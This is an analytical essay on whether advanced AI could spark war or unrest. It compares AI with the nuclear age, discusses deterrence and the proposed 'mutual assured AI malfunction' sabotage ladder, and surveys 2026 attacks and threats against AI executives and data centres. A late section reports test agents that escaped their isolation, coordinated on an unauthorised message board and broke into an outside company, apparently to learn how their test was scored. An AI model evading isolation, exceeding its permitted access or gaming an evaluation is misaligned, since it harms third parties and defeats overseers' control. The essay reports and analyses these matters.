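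The two-period model suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose only the leader has AGI, and its rival's chance of winning a war is 0.1 but will rise to 0.5 once it has AGI too. With the same costs as before, attacking is worth 1.61 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 1.36, so it attacks. Now suppose neither state has AGI and they are evenly matched, but one is about to get it, which will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. For the other state, attacking is worth only 0.85 and waiting is worth up to 1, so there is peace. The chance of winning shifts by 40 percentage points in both cases, but the state with the monopoly can expect to win easily. This is weak support for RAND's ranking, since the gap between the two cases narrows if the states bargain over many years instead of two. The United States had a similar choice when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it didn't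 attack.

The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes from the RAND work that officials who understand how powerful AI might become may also be more tempted to attack a rival over it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. If Ding is right about how slowly power shifts, that expectation is false, but leaders could still act on it.

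AI clearly meets one of the model's conditions, that nobody can enforce a promise. A state about to gain a decisive lead could offer to share the benefits, but its rival could not make it keep its word afterwards. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives this as the main reason to expect a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. It also cites secrecy, Fearon's other cause of war. Governments and companies can hide what their best systems can do, much as Japan hid the quality of its army.

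It is much less clear that AI will cause a large and sudden shift in power. That depends on how far one country gets ahead, how long it stays there, and whether it can turn better AI into military strength before its rival catches up. Even rapid progress doesn't make either country more likely to win a war if both improve equally fast. AI systems that improve themselves could give one country a large lead, but a rival might steal or copy them.

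The declining state would also need to know when to strike. German generals could count railway lines and regiments, but there is no agreed sign that a laboratory is about to build AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House publication whose contributors include Fearon, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. Ambiguity makes a well-timed attack harder, but it could also lead a nervous government to imagine that the critical moment has come.

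An attack would also have to work, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter about the geopolitics of AGI, argues that it probably wouldn't. It says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and even a successful strike would leave many of the researchers alive and copies of their software elsewhere. In the model, if a war settled only today's prize and the rival still rose from 0.2 to 0.7 tomorrow, attacking would be worth 0.88 instead of 1.42, less than the 1.18 from waiting. Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, which would similarly lower the value of an attack.

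The strongest reason to expect restraint between the United States and China is that both have nuclear weapons, so a war could devastate both countries. Covert sabotage is a more likely temptation than open war, because it is less risky and a government can deny it. But the victim might retaliate, or mistake an attack on its data centres for the start of a larger one.

Fearon also writes that a rising state can avoid a preventive war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival take territory to balance their own gains. This may work better for AI than it did for railways, because a government could offer its rival computing power or access to its best models, which are easier to transfer than territory. But it would be strengthening a competitor, and would have to trust that competitor not to use the help to pull ahead.

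None of this protects countries that have neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons. If AI let a leading state disable a weaker country's defences with few losses of its own, the closer parallel would be colonial conquest with steamboats and machine guns. The weaker country might surrender without fighting, and conquerors have often treated people badly after such surrenders.

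## Why have nuclear weapons not led to war between the great powers?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that a sudden gain in power leads to war. In August 1945 the United States became the only country with a weapon that could destroy a city in seconds. Under the bargaining model, this should have been very dangerous, because the Americans would lose their advantage once the Soviet Union built a bomb too. The two governments distrusted each other, and no one could hold either of them to a promise. Yet they never fought a full-scale war, and neither has any other pair of nuclear-armed great powers.

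The peace between the great powers was only partial. American and Chinese soldiers killed each other in large numbers in Korea between 1950 and 1953, though China had no nuclear weapons until 1964.

### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that two senior American science officials had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most American intelligence and military planners were still surprised, and secrecy had helped less than they hoped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes work by Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

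Some people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while it still could. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. But in his speeches Russell mostly wanted America to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of the bomb. In August 1950, when the Soviet Union still had only a handful of bombs, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to force others to cooperate for peace. The government disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union.

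The practical case for attacking the Soviet Union was weak. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating a country that had just survived the German invasion. The Soviet army could have responded by occupying western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, doubted that a surprise attack would make the Soviet government surrender, and added that preventive war was "generally unacceptable to Americans". In terms of the model, war would have caused heavy losses and might not have settled anything. Planners who expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did also saw less reason to hurry.

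### The Baruch Plan

The United States also considered giving up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be left far behind the others. This was a clever answer to the commitment problem because it relied less on promises than on leaving countries little to gain by breaking them. However, the committee wrongly believed that the agency could treat uranium so that power stations could use it but bomb makers couldn't.

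Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the talks, presented a harsher version that June. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the Soviet Union couldn't use its Security Council veto to escape it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would require everyone to destroy their atomic weapons within three months after it took effect. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

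Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. If the talks had broken down halfway through Baruch's plan, the Americans would have had both their bombs and a map of Soviet resources. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have lost their bombs and had to trust that Soviet scientists had stopped work.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran made it worse in the months before Baruch presented the plan. By the middle of 1946, they argue, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Because neither side was seriously trying by the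 end, the episode is poor evidence that international control can't work. It better supports the conclusion that such a plan has only a short time to succeed. The idea of international safeguards survived, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often used force to stop weaker countries from getting the bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the Iraqi raids on an Iranian power station in the 1980s. Israel made two surprise attacks in peacetime, on the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and on a reactor in Syria in 2007.

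Governments seriously considered many other attacks. President Kennedy's officials discussed using small nuclear weapons, or saboteurs from Taiwan, against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Soviet leaders thought about striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute.

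*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) tests what makes states attack other countries' nuclear programs, using every known case from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but didn't carry out. It finds that states attack when they fear what the other country would do with the bomb, and that neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation deters them. Fuhrmann's case histories are less clear about retaliation. He writes that the United States didn't attack China in the 1960s or North Korea in 1994 partly because officials thought the military costs were too high. The statistical result also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show that fear of nuclear retaliation fails to deter attacks.

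Fuhrmann's other main factors are past violent conflict between the two countries, an authoritarian government in the target country, and the raid's chance of success. Iraq and Syria each had one vital site, which made a single raid worthwhile. But even a successful raid can backfire. After the raid on its Osiraq reactor, Iraq began a larger and more determined effort to build a bomb.

These attacks have usually killed few people (eleven at Osiraq), but they can be part of a much larger conflict, as in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, during twelve days of fighting that killed around a thousand people in Iran. By November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the United States and Iran were in a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz.

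New nuclear power has therefore led to preventive attacks, but not on great powers. The question is what protected them.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The most common answer is deterrence. Once each side has a secure second-strike capability, meaning it can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can gain from a major war. In the bargaining model, war would then be so destructive that shifts in power stop mattering. The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, but after a certain point the extra bombs added little to deterrence. This kind of deterrence can't explain why the two countries didn't fight before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, although the Soviet army may have had a similar effect.

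Statistics can't settle whether nuclear weapons have prevented war between the great powers. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found no significant difference between how likely two states with nuclear weapons are to fight a war and how likely two states without them are. It repeated an earlier study's analysis with better methods, and traced that study's estimate that nuclear-armed pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight to a computational error. This doesn't show that deterrence fails, because wars are so rare that even a large effect could go undetected in so few cases. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, would be very unlikely to fight anyway.

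India and Pakistan did go to war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. They fought for control of the mountains near Kargil in Kashmir, and by the usual count about a thousand soldiers died. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent this war, but they may have limited it, since India's air force had orders not to cross the line between the two sides.

Bell and Miller also found that low-level conflict was more common between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They suggest that countries find more interests to defend once they have the weapons. *Does the bomb really embolden*, a reanalysis of their data, reports that the finding depends on questionable assumptions about how similar the pairs of states are. Nuclear weapons may have a clearer effect on who does the fighting. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states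 were significantly more likely to fight indirectly, for example by arming opposite sides in someone else's war. Millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan while the superpowers avoided fighting each other openly. Much of the violence moved to poorer countries, as it had in the age of steamboats and machine guns.

In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), a conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, because both sides fear that any fighting could turn nuclear. If this is right, the incentive to strike first makes wars rarer, but any war that does start is more likely to become nuclear.

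### Treaties and the taboo

Treaties came too late to explain the early peace. The superpowers signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and first agreed to limit their own missiles in 1972. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaties then helped to preserve deterrence. In 1972, for instance, both sides agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first.

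A norm against using nuclear weapons seems to have prevented nuclear attacks, but it is a poor explanation of why the great powers didn't fight each other at all, because it may also have made some conventional wars easier to start. The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though North Vietnam had none with which to retaliate. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul examines wars in which a country without nuclear weapons attacked one that had them, such as Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers correctly expected their enemies not to use nuclear weapons.

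### Two near misses

The remaining explanation is luck. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. They had told Moscow what such charges meant, but the crew apparently never received the message. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, and the temperature inside was above 45°C.

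Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. In another account, the crisis came a few minutes later, when American planes fired warning shots over the surfaced submarine. Savitsky ordered a dive to attack, but called it off when Arkhipov noticed that a destroyer was signalling an apology. Some veterans doubt that Savitsky would ever have fired, but Arkhipov happened to be on this submarine rather than one of the three other Soviet submarines in the area.

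The second case began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm. He later said he had been only about half sure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

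Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself. If he had passed on the warning, Soviet leaders might have waited for confirmation from their radar, which would have shown no missiles. So it's hard to say how close the world came to nuclear war in either case. Even so, both cases show that peace sometimes depended on one person's judgement under pressure.

### How much can eighty years prove?

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of a low risk than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still be about 45% (0.99 to the power of 80).

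| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The record makes a constant annual risk of 5% very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Over the next 80 years, a 0.1% annual risk would mean about an 8% chance of war, while a 1% annual risk would mean about a 55% chance. The real risk has also varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

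Deterrence best explains why the great powers didn't choose to fight, and luck probably explains part of why they didn't go to war by accident.

### Arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming.

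Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" in which the two countries would avoid anything drastic for six months while they talked. The six months passed without a new treaty, and in late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations on a replacement hadn't begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Russia and its allies said they regretted that no one had carried out Moscow's proposal to keep to the old limits, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is one side's version.

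Donald Trump wants China to join a new agreement, but China says its arsenal is much too small for it to join. Kommersant's *Три в уме* cites estimates of about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. Russia wants any wider agreement to count British and French weapons.

On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same about nuclear war in 1985 and went on to agree on deep cuts and inspections, so the new declaration could still lead to arms-control agreements.

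If treaties were the main reason for the peace, the risk of war should now be much higher. If the main reason was deterrence, the immediate danger has risen less, but each side now knows less about what the other is building.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that deterrence could also restrain a race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they proposed this. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect that if one country seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project. Since every government knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying.

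They describe the sabotage as a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

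Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to maintain the balance by making clear what they would attack and when, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them.

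In the bargaining model, reliable sabotage would remove the reason for a preventive war, because the rival's chance of winning would never rise suddenly. But MAIM resembles the attacks on nuclear programmes more than the nuclear stand-off. The superpowers threatened to retaliate if attacked, so they never had to act as long as nobody attacked. Under MAIM, a government has to decide when a rival's project has become too dangerous and strike first, before the project has hurt anyone. States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries that had one vital site. The United States didn't attack China's programme in the 1960s, though it was a much easier target than China's AI industry is now.

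Secret sabotage is more plausible than bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme, and a delay of some months might not stop a country that is far ahead.

Others want nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make AI systems more resilient would weaken the threat of sabotage. Hatz also describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that countries should threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. If believable, those threats would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The two sides disagree about whether it is more dangerous for one country to get superintelligence first or for attacks on data centres to become a habit. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to gain lasting control over the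 rest will accept a much greater risk of such attacks.

A deeper difference between the two technologies, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious point of that kind. Two countries with 1,000 warheads each can feel safe enough to stop building more, but if they had equally good AI, each might still fear that the other's next model would give it a decisive lead.

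### What inspectors could count

Governments that didn't want to rely on threats would need a way to check each other's promises. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which helps inspectors. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials found only in some parts of the world. The table compares what inspectors could count in each case.

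| Object | How inspectors could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | weigh it at known plants and look for traces of it elsewhere | secret plants |
| Deployed warheads and missiles | visit bases and watch silos by satellite | warheads in storage |
| AI chips | follow sales from the few companies that make the best ones | smuggled chips, which give off no radiation |
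| Data centres | find large ones by satellite and by their use of electricity | what the computers are doing |
| Trained models and other software | examine them on site, if the owner allows it | copies, and new methods that need fewer chips |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips because they are physical and their supply chain is concentrated. They accept that the comparison does not hold for trained models, because a thief can copy a model but not plutonium.

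Data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside whether one is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the code broke the rules, without revealing its secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and they would probably argue over who should build it.

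Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In most of the studies Hatz reviews, researchers doubt that anyone could simply copy it. The agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, private companies do most AI research, and AI changes faster than international bodies usually do. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments that the danger is real.

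Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. In a 2023 study that Hatz describes, he argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, provided inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods before they need them. The nuclear powers developed theirs slowly, and American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, 42 years after Baruch presented his plan.

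## How peaceful has the AI transition been so far?

Governments haven't gone to war over AI, though they have no treaty on it. Up to late October 2026, most of the violence connected with AI came from a few people in the United States, and they killed no one. McCabe (2026) examined the record in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the analysis covers two attacks that meet CSIS's definition of terrorism, which is violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to frighten a wider public into political change. McCabe found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them.

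### Attacks on people

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had cleared the way for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but some residents worried about pollution and how much water and electricity it would use. Police hadn't arrested anyone by late October, Exame reports.

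On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set a gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he went there within an hour of the attack, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which urged people to kill AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

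His alleged motive was fear of AI itself. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes court filings that say he warned of "impending extinction" and wrote that he must "lead by example" if he was going to tell others to kill. He worked part-time in a pizzeria, but the writings officials have described are about the end of humanity, not jobs. If the officials are right, the case supports Jedlička's argument that people can turn to violence over what they expect a technology to do.

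The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for the explosives offence and 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm. The state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder, carry 19 years to life. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026) and later to the federal explosives charges. His public defender called the attack a "property crime, at best" (The Indian Express, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*). At a July hearing, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

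Police also wondered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two days after the fire, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. The shooting may have had nothing to do with AI. Many headlines treated it as a second attack on Altman, but the police statement mentioned neither him nor a motive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026). The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reports that officers booked the two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm.

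A plot in June could have been far deadlier. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that five people face charges of conspiracy to murder over a plan to set off drones carrying explosives above the crowd at a martial arts event at the White House, and then shoot people as they fled. The investigation began four days before the event, when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police, and without her call the attack might have gone ahead. The group's grievances included data centres, and The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, says the objection was to their water use. The plot was not mainly an attack on AI, but people who were already planning violence had added AI to their reasons.

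Employees of AI companies have also received threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and the police made no arrest.

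### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may convince himself that murdering them would save lives.

The groups that give such warnings condemned the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, said that Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". The warnings may have influenced him, but thousands of other people have read them and responded by signing petitions or holding placards, so reading them is a poor predictor of violence. The attack also does not show that the warnings are false, and if they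 are true, keeping quiet about them would be dangerous too.

### Threats against data centres

The fullest count of threats against data centres comes from an October 2026 CNN investigation, described in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. It found that police in dozens of American towns and counties had responded to such threats more than 100 times in a year. Police reports describe about 70 alleged threats, acts of intimidation or planned attacks, as well as more than ten bomb threats at building sites. The sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres are exceptionally concentrated, recorded at least nine incidents.

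With few exceptions, such as the Indianapolis shooting, these threats did not lead to violence. The World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that also reported CNN's findings, reports that thousands of workers left a site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, in April after someone wrote a bomb threat in a portable toilet. The same thing happened a month later, and the police found nothing either time.

The count covers very different kinds of behaviour. In Troy, Illinois, police arrested a man hours after he wrote on Facebook that nobody would build a planned data centre if people started shooting those involved. He faces charges of intimidation and harassment, and says the police took his words out of context. Posting a comment like that takes much less commitment than breaking into a mill to smash machines. But threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out, because a town loses some of its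 democracy when its officials are afraid to vote for a project. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats over a data centre.

The authorities have responded mostly with arrests and surveillance, though police have sometimes used force against protesters. The Intercept (2026) obtained reports on data-centre critics from several fusion centres, which are offices where local police and federal agencies share intelligence. Officials say these reports aren't meant to treat lawful speech as a crime. Anthropic is also building a system to monitor its opponents, according to *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

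A company that has received death threats has good reason to watch for more. But most people who oppose data centres are ordinary residents, and if they learn that attending a meeting puts them in a police file, some may stop using peaceful methods.

### Protest, strikes and local bans

Residents have often won without violence. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that more than 500 local governments have restricted data centres, though this is only a rough guide because restrictions range from bans to extra planning rules. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, estimated that local campaigns blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects between late March and June 2025. The English weavers, by contrast, repeatedly petitioned Parliament and got almost nothing.

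People who fear superintelligence have turned to protest, since town councils can't do much for them when a company that loses one site can build at another. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that new volunteers for PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 681 people volunteered in one week. PauseAI held protests in London, Paris and Berlin. Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 people, goes further and disrupts industry events. At a dinner in London in October, its members unfurled a banner and shouted slogans until staff wrestled them out of the room.

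Workers have also gone on strike over AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules that bar studios from making writers use it or crediting it for a script. Video game performers struck for most of a year from July 2024, mainly to stop companies copying their voices and movements without consent or pay. Both groups had unions, and studios still needed their work. A union whose members AI could already replace would have much less power, as Swedish farm labourers did when electric threshing arrived.

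Many more people worry about AI than protest against it. Krištopaitytė reports that 52% of Americans worry about AI. In a CNN poll in September, nearly nine in ten respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, generally because of jobs and human relationships rather than extinction.

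Worry is a poor measure of support for violence, and surveys that ask about violence directly often exaggerate it. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed this for party politics in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). Some respondents weren't paying attention, and others interpreted the questions differently. With clearer questions and attentive respondents, the typical estimate of support fell from 18.5% to 2.9%. Any poll on violence against AI companies will have the same problem. But even 1% of American adults is more than two million people, and we can't tell from a survey whether a handful of them will act.

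### Who has lost work?

The clearest sign of lost work is among young people in office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare age groups in jobs that AI could affect a lot, such as programming and customer service, with those in less exposed jobs. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to those in less exposed jobs. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Older workers in the most exposed jobs had done much better, perhaps because they had learned things from experience that aren't in textbooks.

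AI may not be the whole cause. Interest rates began to rise in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm, but not of one that hit only its junior programmers.

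Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers as a whole. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. They found no clear change in pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. In the United States, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (2025) found that people have moved between occupations only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than they did when computers and the internet spread.

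These findings are compatible. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would remove less than 0.4% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in national figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves titled their update *No Widespread Displacement*. But the Danish and Yale results are from 2025 or earlier, before the most capable AI agents, so they provide little evidence about what firms are doing with those agents now.

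The people at risk are also different this time. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers, and that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. Unlike the knitters and farm labourers, programmers and lawyers can vote, and many know how to lobby.

So far, experienced workers are keeping their jobs while newcomers struggle to get in, which is close to the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. Someone who was never hired has no job to strike from and probably no union. That makes organised protest harder, but these people could still cause unrest. In *The Problem of an Excess of Educated Men in Western Europe* (1970), the historian Lenore O'Boyle described how people feared unrest from educated young men who couldn't find suitable posts in the decades before the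 revolutions of 1848.

### Harm done by AI agents

People caused all the violence described so far, but AI agents have also done harm. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that was not part of the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

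Nobody was physically hurt, so this was harm rather than violence. But it differs from how earlier technologies led to conflict. Labourers could riot over a threshing machine, and an army could conquer with rifles, but neither technology could attack someone its owner didn't want to attack. If AI agents broke into a hospital or a power grid in the same way, people could die even though nobody had decided to harm them.

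### What governments have done

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones struck Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March, and that Iran warned other American technology companies they could be next. The data centres did not cause Iran's war with the United States, but the strikes show that some governments will attack commercial computing facilities in wartime. The outages were temporary, which supports the doubts about whether bombing could stop a rival's AI programme for long.

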